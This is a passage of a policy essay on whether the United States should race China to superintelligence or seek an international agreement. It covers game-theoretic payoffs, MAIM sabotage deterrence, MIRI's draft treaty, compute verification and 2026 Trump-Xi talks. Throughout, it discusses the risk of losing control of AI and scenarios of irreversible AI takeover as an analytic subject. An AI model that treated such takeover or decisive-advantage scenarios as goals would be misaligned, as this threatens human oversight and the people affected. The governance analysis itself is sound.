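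Tegmark would rather governments allowed only "tool AI", which people can control and use for particular goals, such as discovering drugs or driving cars. A company could not build AGI until it had shown with numbers that the risk was low enough, as makers of jet engines must. He expects the United States and China to adopt such rules separately, each to protect itself, and then to press other countries to follow, so no treaty would be needed at first. But nobody can yet calculate the risk of AGI as engineers can for jet engines, so the rule would amount to a ban of unknown length, and each government would want to know that the other was enforcing it.

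A government that takes loss of control seriously may still decide to race. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it races, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, whether China loses control or gains a decisive advantage. Racing then looks half as dangerous as holding back. Holding back becomes the safer choice if the chance of losing control is above 20 per cent, as Tegmark evidently believes, or if an agreement reduces the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to less than 10 per cent.

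One early commenter on Tegmark's essay thought the real disagreement was whether loss of control is more dangerous than permanent authoritarian rule. The example supports this, because the decision depends on comparing the two dangers, and a person can accept everything Tegmark says about the difficulty of control and still fear authoritarian rule more.

### Would China strike first?

People who want to race believe that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman's main argument is that anyone who holds both beliefs should expect a race to be extremely dangerous. They do not defend either belief.

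One danger is war. If China believed the United States was about to gain the power to disarm it, it might attack American data centres and chip factories with cyber or conventional weapons. China would be betting that the United States would not use nuclear weapons in response to a limited attack. Katzke and Futerman note that Amodei's talk of "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991" gives China and Russia good reason to worry.

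Even if the United States avoided a war, it could still lose control of its AI. A system that could defeat every army and every other AI system would probably come from very rapid progress, which would leave researchers little time to develop new ways to control it. And even if the United States kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have enormous power over other Americans.

Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States might race without provoking an attack:

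- China might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing to build one, and the United States would have no need to beat it.
- The United States might hide its project. This is unlikely to work, because China could observe its data centres, energy use, supply chains and researchers.
- China might think that it had a good chance of winning. It would believe this only if the race were close, and then the United States would have no buffer for safety work.

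A serious problem for a wide-lead strategy is that a lead wide enough to leave time for safety may also convince China that it cannot catch up, which is when an attack would make most sense. China could erase the lead by stealing the American work, but preventing the theft would give it more reason to use force.

Katzke and Futerman cite Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues' war game about an AI race, in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Players in a game risk nothing, so this is weak evidence about what governments would do.

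Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that China would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. Cyberattacks might not stop an American project, and it is hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if one country could see that the other's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

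Aschenbrenner wants the leader to pause for safety work at that point. A six-month pause would give China six more months to attack, when it had the clearest reason to. The pause might instead reassure China, but only if China could confirm that the Americans had stopped. Rendall and colleagues also object that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the United States being able to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable losses once it has won the race, and on an American government that cares about safety. They think the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned, though its AI Action Plan recommends research on control.

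A race could also lead to war without a deliberate attack on data centres. Inspectors can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so each side might overestimate its own strength and expect to win. A country that feared a surprise attack might let AI make some decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war between the two countries.

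### Could the leader reassure its rival?

The United States might reduce the danger of an attack by convincing China that it would not use its lead to destroy the Chinese state. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) call this strategy restraint and examine how the United States could carry it out. They argue that restraint would benefit the United States itself, because even a war that it won would be extremely damaging. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes arranged its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a war.

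Promises are hard to believe when one side is about to become much stronger. A country normally keeps its word partly because it will need others to trust it later, but a country with a decisive advantage might no longer need anyone's trust. A country with aggressive aims could also pretend to be peaceful until it had that advantage. A country's intentions may also change if new leaders take over or its current leaders are tempted by their new power.

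Patell and Guest list some measures that might still help, including diplomacy, limits on how officials may use powerful AI, and instructions in the AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty. They think these would probably not be enough if China were certain that the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage and wanted to use it against China. But China is unlikely to be certain of either. The measures would only have to make China confident enough of its safety to prefer waiting to war, and only until it caught up.

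A country that wants a lead of a year or two can reassure its rivals more easily than one that wants permanent dominance. Amodei's entente strategy is less reassuring to China's leaders because he hopes that superior AI will help to spread democracy. Promises by American companies might not reassure them either. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers regarded Google DeepMind's capabilities as an extension of the American state's.

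### How sure would each side have to be?

If a race is this dangerous for both countries, each should prefer that neither races. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with made-up payoffs. The table shows one country's payoffs, and its rival's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

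If the rival holds back, the state does better by holding back too (10 instead of 2). If the rival races, the state does better by racing (1 instead of 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, since neither state can gain by changing only its own choice, but both states prefer mutual restraint.

A state never knows for certain what its rival will do. Suppose it thinks the rival will hold back with probability p. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. The state should hold back if

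10p > 1 + p, which simplifies to p > 1/9

With these payoffs, an 11 per cent chance that the rival will hold back is enough to make holding back the better choice. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could prevent a race even if it were far from perfect.

A government that believed it would lose its independence by holding back alone might value that outcome at −7 instead of 0. It would then hold back only if it were at least 50 per cent sure that its rival would too. If it expected to win the race safely and valued that victory at 11, it would race even if it were certain that its rival would not, which would make the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

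Like Katzke and Futerman's paper, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to restraint, in this case a moratorium on superintelligence. But an American president who expects to keep control, or a Chinese leader who thinks Americans made up the danger, would not expect the payoffs shown in the table.

### Deterring a bid for dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They expect states to threaten sabotage when a rival is close to superintelligence, and they think these threats could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang founded the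 AI data company Scale AI.

The name MAIM comes from mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power avoids attacking because the other could still destroy it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that under MAIM a state would disrupt a dangerous AI project before it succeeded, rather than retaliate after an attack. The United States has tried to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme in this way. The clearest reason to act would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human help.

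States would begin with milder sabotage and escalate if the project continued. They would tell each other what they considered unacceptable and avoid hardening their own data centres in ways that looked like preparation for a breakout. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to lead to agreements, because states that could damage each other's projects would have a reason to accept inspections.

Under MAIM, an American lead would be safe only while it was too small to look decisive. MAIM and the wide-lead strategy also conflict on security. Amodei and Aschenbrenner want American companies to protect their models much better against theft, but that could make it harder for China to see what the companies were doing. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that someone who prefers MAIM to an American race might therefore oppose the highest level of security.

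Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well keep going and hope the sabotage fails. David Abecassis makes a similar objection in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down even if nobody attacked. That is a good reason to expect delay, but in making this argument they concede that some states might not be deterred.

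Another problem is deciding when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney point out that a nuclear attack is a clear red line, while AI improves gradually. A state could enlarge its training runs a little at a time without ever giving its rivals an obvious moment to intervene. Abecassis fears that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections have it taking months or years. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force. They have not said exactly how destructive, yet no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

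Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and estimates the chance of each, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
2. China will respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60 per cent).
3. The United States will then back down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent).

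Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. The figures are one researcher's judgement, and they also imply a substantial chance, about 17 per cent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4), that China will attack and the United States will not back down. Backing down might also lead to a peaceful, joint slowdown, while refusing could lead to war.

One of Delaney's reasons for doubting that China would attack is that China may expect to copy American advances quickly or steal the models, and so never fall far enough behind to need sabotage. His estimates do not depend explicitly on the size of the lead, but a wider lead and better security would weaken this reason. Chip controls would weaken it too, because China might be unable to compete even with a stolen model if it had too few chips to run it.

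Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to use sabotage because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents similarly expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to threaten cyberattacks if an American monopoly seems close. So even if the United States reassured China, it would still have to consider Russia, another nuclear power. Erica Lonergan is more sceptical of MAIM, which she presents in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (2025) as an example of the hype about AI's effect on deterrence.

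The United States could try to deter sabotage in turn. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends that the country commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if another state steals a model's parameters or attacks American AI infrastructure, and calls the lack of such a strategy a significant gap. This strategy would protect the lead from theft and everyday hacking, but China might still attack if it thought its survival was at stake, and the promised response would then make escalation more likely.

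### Who would hold the power at home?

Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy, the reason most people give for wanting the United States to win, would survive the victory. The company, project leader or security agency in control of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country as well as over China, so a coup would be far more likely to succeed. The two authors would still rather see a democratic United States dominate the world than China or Russia.

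A leader trying to seize power today needs soldiers and officials to obey, and some of them may refuse. AI systems could replace many of those people. Katzke and Futerman therefore want a superintelligence to follow constitutional principles even when its operators tell it otherwise, as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. They think a race makes this harder, because the winning system would come from a rushed and secret project that the public could not oversee.

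Amodei admits this danger. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he counted AI companies among those who might use powerful AI to take power, though he found this awkward to say as the head of one. He also wanted democracies to set firm limits on using AI for surveillance and propaganda against their own citizens. The coalition he later proposed would require its members to reject AI-powered repression, but that rule would be hard to enforce against the United States if the coalition depended on American AI.

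Supporters of a wide lead can reply that China already concentrates power in one party, so a Chinese victory would be no safer for democracy. This is a good argument against letting China win, but it does not show that an American victory would be safe. It also gives Americans a reason to build legal and technical safeguards before anyone has a decisive advantage. A lead could provide time to build these safeguards too, but only if the people who stood to gain the power were willing to wait.

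How the United States organises its AI development also matters. Competition between American companies makes it hard for any of them to slow down, but it also means no single company has the best AI for long. A single national project would solve the problem of slowing down, because the government could order it to pause, but it would also put the most powerful AI in far fewer hands.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

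The danger of seeking dominance depends partly on whether China is already seeking it. American restraint will not end the race if China is already racing as fast as it can, but an American bid for dominance could start a race if China isn't.

Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. They see none of the secrecy and strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they think China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it wants to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, as saying that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes "almost entirely" from people and organisations associated with the United States. American technology companies, which benefit from policies that favour fast development, have promoted the story.

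Some evidence suggests that China has priorities other than superintelligence. Delaney writes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will lead to superintelligence. Similarly, Astral Codex Ten describes Chinese planners as caring most about putting AI into factories, robots and weapons. Beijing also restricted purchases of American H200 chips when Washington offered them, which would make sense if it cared more about building its own chip industry than about reaching superintelligence as soon as possible.

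There is some evidence that China may be pursuing superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about it. Xi's call to "face up to the gap" shows that he wants to catch up in AI, but that is a different aim from racing to superintelligence. Chinese companies may also be more ambitious than their government. Rendall and colleagues rely largely on Western analysts, whose sources might show little trace of a secret Chinese project.

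The public evidence therefore favours the view that China is competing hard in AI but is not racing as a nation to build superintelligence. This weakens the case for an American race, which rests partly on the claim that China will otherwise get there first. It also makes an attack less likely for now, because a government that doubts superintelligence is possible has little reason to risk war over it. Both conclusions could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to believe, because of new American models, that superintelligence is possible.

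China could also develop dangerous AI without racing. Its companies have stayed about seven months behind the American frontier, partly by learning from American models. If they keep that pace, they could reach a dangerous capability soon after the Americans do. Supporters of a wide lead can fairly cite this as a reason to keep China further behind. But it also means American companies largely determine when China reaches that point, so if they race, the Chinese systems they fear would arrive sooner.

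## Do short leads make an international agreement the better strategy?

A leader whose rival stays about seven months behind has little time to be careful. Many people who want an international agreement on AI start from that fact. Their full argument is:

1. A lead over a capable rival lasts only months.
2. Making the most dangerous AI safe takes longer than that.
3. A leader that stops alone for longer than its lead loses the frontier to a rival that has not stopped.
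4. Being careful enough therefore requires the rivals to slow down too.
5. Only an agreement will make them slow down for long enough.
6. The leading states can reach such an agreement in time and enforce it.

People who make this argument often stop at the fourth step, having shown only that a lead may be too short. They haven't shown that an agreement would do better, because states might fail to reach one or might break it.

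### Testing the argument

The American lead could be longer by 2028. IFP puts it at about eight months today and thinks better policy might extend it to more than two years. It estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China. The advantage in usable compute is only about tenfold, because Chinese companies also obtain American chips and may be ordering others from foreign factories through front companies. IFP thinks the advantage could be well over a hundredfold if the United States stopped this and tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment. With a catch-up rate of 10, a hundredfold advantage gives a lead of about 14 months. Ending distillation would add about seven months, according to an industry estimate that IFP cites. A lead of nearly two years is therefore possible, but only if almost every measure works.

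It is harder to say whether safety work would take longer than the lead lasts, because estimates of the delay it needs range from days to decades. A six-month pause barely fits within the present lead, while a 20-year halt would outlast any lead. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the safety research quickly can reject the argument at this step.

A leader that stops alone still gains something. The AI Futures Project notes that American companies could speed up again if China were about to overtake them. In its illustrative example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and careful American regulation could reduce this to about 40 per cent while keeping the country ahead. In that example, the United States uses its lead well and still faces a terrible risk. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down alone gains a year or so at most,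 while an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades.

A long halt has to cover every country that could build frontier AI, not only the US and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if China stopped too but nobody else did, the next closest developer would catch up within a couple of years.

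Rivals might slow down even without an agreement. China would have less to copy if American companies slowed down, and its government might regulate AI because it feared the same dangers. The United States could also try to force a slowdown through chip controls or sabotage, but chip controls would not completely stop Chinese companies, and sabotage could start a war. Without an agreement, neither country would have a good way to check that the other was still holding back. That may not matter much if the pause lasts a few months, but it would matter if the pause lasts several years.

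The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that states can reach an agreement in time. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist.

### A treaty to postpone superintelligence

MIRI published its draft agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would prevent anyone from developing superintelligence until people knew how to do it safely, which could take decades. People could keep using existing AI.

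The draft treaty bans training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations (a one followed by 24 zeros). Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs need neither. DeepSeek used about four times the maximum to train R1, so nobody could train another model on that scale under the treaty.

To enforce the limits, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also ban research that would make cheating harder to detect or bring superintelligence closer, because better training methods could produce more capable models without breaking the limit on compute.

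The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council that runs the agreement. They would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and could impose sanctions on those that refused to join. Scher and colleagues also describe how states could build up to the full treaty in stages.

They acknowledge that, under the treaty, the world would go without the benefits of more advanced AI, companies and financial markets would lose money, and inspections might expose secrets. The United States would also give up its technological lead. The treaty would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, though they think the present course creates more.

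Whether these drawbacks are worth accepting depends mainly on how likely loss of control is. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction unacceptable, and they don't think developers are on track to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives. A government that put the risk at 1 per cent and expected great benefits from AI would probably look for a milder agreement.

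### Slower development instead of a halt

The AI Futures Project published a milder plan in July 2026. *AI 2040* is a scenario in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its subtitle, "Plan A", signals that this is a recommendation, not a forecast. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, say the plan would replace a race with roughly a decade of slower, more open development.

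In the scenario, governments prevent automated research from causing an intelligence explosion. Developers publish all their AI research, which helps safety researchers and makes work on new capabilities harder to hide. Companies in several countries reach similar capabilities, so no project gets far ahead. This is almost the reverse of the entente strategy, in which the coalition's safety comes from its superiority.

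One reader of the announcement objected that the scenario includes too little about politics. It seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will share its writers' view of AI as a race to superintelligence that only a deal with China can slow. The reader also wondered why a government so alarmed would not take over the AI companies.

Many people inside those companies want governments to at least prepare for a slowdown. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that countries would need to deliberately slow automated AI development. According to IFP, the signers claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that having the option to slow down is a good response.

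IFP finds some support for the first claim. It cites a simple METR forecast that AI will be able to do more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested that full automation could come by 2028. How much this would accelerate AI, and how dangerous it would be, is less certain. IFP also objects that "pacing" is vague enough to cover many policies.

It proposes a more precise version, in which experts would first identify which kinds of automated research would be seriously dangerous, and at what level. If a company crossed such a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move researchers and compute to safety work, defences against AI attacks, or useful products. AI might still advance much faster than it does today.

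IFP does not want to slow AI down yet. Its 23 recommendations include stricter chip controls to widen the American lead and talks with China to prepare for an agreement. It expects a wider lead to give the United States more time and leverage, but it doesn't think a lead is enough. Chinese companies will eventually face the same dangers because training keeps getting cheaper.

MIRI's treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence, the AI Futures Project's plan would slow it down, and IFP's proposal would limit only the most dangerous research, and only if such research appeared. So an objection to a decades-long halt may not apply to an agreement about automated research.

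### Fast catch-up also makes an agreement harder to keep

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of AI. This shortens leads, but it would also undermine a fixed limit on compute. At a catch-up rate of 10, a developer needs only 10²³ operations next year to match what 10²⁴ achieves now, and 10²² the year after. To keep AI at the same level, states would have to lower the limit tenfold every year.

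The small groups of chips that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored would soon become a problem. If each H100 does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, sixteen of them would take about two years to do 10²⁴ operations but about a week to do 10²². The table shows how long it would be before 10²² operations could achieve what 10²⁴ achieved at the start of the agreement.

| Catch-up rate during the agreement | Time until 10²² operations are enough |
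|---|---|
| 10 | 2 years |
| 3 | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 11 years |
| 1.25 | 21 years |

A treaty that had to last 20 years could rely on these limits only if the catch-up rate fell from about 10 to about 1.25. The rate probably would fall, because researchers would have less compute for experiments and no new frontier models to copy. But a fall that large would require an effective ban on research into better methods. Such a ban is much harder to police than a stock of chips, because researchers can develop ideas on paper or test them on a few computers. MIRI's draft therefore restricts research as well as compute, which requires some of its most intrusive rules.

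An agreement could also make a later race faster. If companies kept buying chips but could not use them to build better AI, they would accumulate unused capacity, which the AI Futures Project calls "dry tinder". If the stock of chips grew fivefold a year, a state that broke the agreement after three years would have 125 times as much compute for building better AI as it had when the agreement began. The project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which states would destroy the chips they had added since then if the agreement collapsed. Each side might hold a switch that could disable the other's chips. That would reduce the reward for cheating, but each country would have to give its rival power over part of its economy.

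On the other hand, fast catch-up limits what a cheater can gain. If the honest side discovers the violation and resumes its own work, it might catch up within months. Someone who thinks a lead of a few months is worth little should not worry much about a cheater gaining one. But if such a lead would be decisive, a country that stopped would be taking a large risk, and even a brief secret sprint by another country could be disastrous. An agreement is therefore safest if states make it before a short lead in AI could be decisive.

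Either way, states need to detect cheating quickly. IFP describes several methods, such as measuring a data centre's power use to infer what it is doing, rerunning samples of its work, and having a trusted AI system inspect it and then erase its own memory. None is ready, and even by optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on the technology. Until the technology improves, IFP expects a reliable agreement to need large-scale inspections or the closure of data centres. Intelligence agencies would also have to look for undeclared data centres.

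### When would both countries choose to stop?

Even a country that can detect cheating must first want an agreement. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* examines when self-interest would lead two states to accept a moratorium on superintelligence. Each state either races or pauses. A state that wins safely gets 1. A state that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 (the loser benefits as much as the winner) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). A catastrophe gives both states −C, where C may be much greater than 1. Pausing removes the danger but reduces a state's chance of winning, while racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI experts.

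A simplified example shows how self-interest could favour a pause. Suppose two evenly matched states each have a 50 per cent chance of winning if both pause, and a state that races while the other pauses has a 90 per cent chance. If W is 1, pausing is worth 0.5 on average. Racing is worth

0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

so a state should join the pause if C is at least about 2, meaning that a catastrophe is at least twice as bad as a safe victory is good. If W falls to 0.7, C needs to be only about 1.1, because coming second is less frightening.

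In this example, a state that expects its rival to race should still race when C is 2. That is the trust dilemma again. The full model also allows for differences in capability and for uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence. It has four possible results:

- In Safe Harmony, both states fear a catastrophe so much that they pause.
- In Trust, both prefer a mutual pause, but each will race if it expects the other to.
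- In Preemption, both race because they fear losing more than they fear a catastrophe. This is most likely when they are almost level.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses but the follower races, hoping to overtake it.

If a leader uses its lead to pause without an agreement, the danger is subversion. The follower is less likely to attempt it when C is larger or W is smaller, so sharing the benefits of AI could help keep a pause in place. Moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also helps, because states are less tempted to race for something that may be impossible.

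The researchers admit that conditions for a moratorium look limited today, but they argue that people are taking loss of control more seriously. They cite public statements by leading scientists and a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. This is little evidence of what leaders in Beijing think, and they would have to share the fear. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

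The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objects that a unilateral US moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage. It notes that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan to develop superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a good objection to stopping alone, but it doesn't apply to an agreement that would bind Alibaba too.

### Is it better to negotiate from a lead or from a level position?

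Anthropic thinks the best time to engage China on AI safety is when the United States is far ahead. Goldstein and Salib (2025), by contrast, argue that a truce makes more sense the closer the two countries are in AI. Their commentary, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, appeared on the Institute for Law & AI's website after DeepSeek released R1, which many Americans took as a reason to race harder.

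They compare the contest to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts nine and a half miles ahead might sensibly run. Two runners who start level should call off the race if they can. Similarly, two countries with equal chances of dominating the world or being dominated should prefer to share the benefits of AI.

In a simple example, victory is worth 1 to either side, defeat −1 and a truce 0. If the United States has an even chance of winning, the race is worth 0 on average to both sides, so both will prefer a truce if they dislike risk. If the United States has a 90 per cent chance, the race is worth 0.8 on average to the United States and −0.8 to China, which makes China much more eager for a truce and the United States much less so.

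Both views are therefore partly right, because a wide lead gives China more reason to accept American terms, as Anthropic expects, but gives the United States less reason to offer a truce. The two sides also want different agreements. Anthropic wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States stays ahead, whereas Goldstein and Salib want a deal between equals.

If racing creates a risk of losing control of AI that lowers each side's expected payoff by another 1, the race is worth −0.2 even to a country with a 90 per cent chance of winning. A leader far ahead would then want an agreement too, but only if its government believed the risk was real.

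Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that each extra bit of lead may be worth more than the last. An AI that is 5 per cent better than the rival's might bring 5 per cent more economic output, while one that is 10 per cent better brings 20 per cent more. They accept that a country well ahead should then race harder. But they argue that when two countries are almost level, extra effort gains little and the rival can match it. This reply weakens if automated research lets a small lead grow quickly, so it supports making a deal before that happens.

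The moratorium game shows a different problem with negotiating when neither side is ahead. Two evenly matched countries have the most to gain from a truce, but they may also be the most tempted to break it, because a short sprint could put either of them in front. Goldstein and Salib explain why close rivals would want to sign an agreement, but such rivals also need better inspections to keep it. Stafford and Trager's earlier model gives some reason for hope about a moderate lead. They found that two states can avoid a race only when the gap is neither too small nor too large, though nobody knows whether seven months falls in that range.

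Waiting for a wider lead before negotiating is also risky. Anthropic's target date for its wide lead is 2028, when it expects transformative AI. If the United States began negotiating only then, it would have to agree on rules and build a verification system while the most dangerous AI was arriving. Scher and colleagues warn that delay also makes an agreement harder to enforce, because there will be more chips, spread among more owners. The two countries can start work on verification now without settling how large the lead should be when they sign. IFP's combination of stricter controls and early talks is therefore reasonable, provided the controls do not cause China to leave the talks.

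### What could the United States offer in chips?

If a wide lead produces the best agreement, the United States should tighten export controls now and offer to relax them later. But relaxing them would give up the source of its leverage, because once China had the chips, it could keep them and break the agreement. The United States could reduce this risk by selling chips only to data centres that inspectors monitor, much as MIRI's draft would give members access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses.

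If parity produces the best agreement, tighter controls make a deal less likely by widening the gap. Goldstein and Salib instead suggest a joint AI laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, equal control and equal shares of the tax revenue. Both countries would get the laboratory's best models at the same time, so neither would have to fear a sudden disadvantage. The laboratory would make war less likely, but Goldstein and Salib want it to stay at the frontier, and unless it chose to go slowly, it could still build AI that nobody controlled.

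Controls on chipmaking equipment may be worth keeping whether the goal is a wide lead or an international agreement, because it is easier to track chips when a few companies make nearly all of them. IFP wants a register of AI chips that could help verify an agreement. If China builds a large chip industry, the United States will lose this source of information and much of what it could offer in a bargain.

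Beijing seems to want the controls to stop. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis, says in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* that it is very important for China to halt the "spiral of additional export controls". But China may not concede much for the chips now on offer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few H200s, the best chips it may buy under licence, because it was building its own supply. According to Asia Times (2026), the prevailing view in China is that more restrictions will only speed up this effort. Beijing might therefore value a promise of no new restrictions more than another shipment of second-best chips.

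### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

When Trump received Xi at the White House in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the Trump administration's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of "artificial intelligence". But the Chinese statement quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls the talks an "AI Dialogue".

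On 10 November, Bessent said in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them. He also said Americans should have "no illusions" about their differences with China.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new American limits on renting chips abroad took effect. Afterwards Bessent announced that the two had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He told CNBC that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency reported a more general statement from Xi, that the two countries should work together to prevent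 security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

Those words could support a broader agreement, but neither leader is reported to have proposed a limit on AI capabilities or a way to check what the other country is building. The military commitment also does not define a "major" action. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, at the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

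Amodei's September plan went further and allowed for a full pause if each side could verify it. As a more modest next step, IFP suggests that the two governments use their dialogue to draft shared guidelines for automated AI research and discuss which verification methods they might accept. American and Chinese companies set a small precedent when they signed the same voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

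After Shenzhen, Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also had to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce. China would want relief from chip controls in those talks, and the United States would want rare earths. Either country could use up its leverage winning trade concessions before they discussed any limit on AI.
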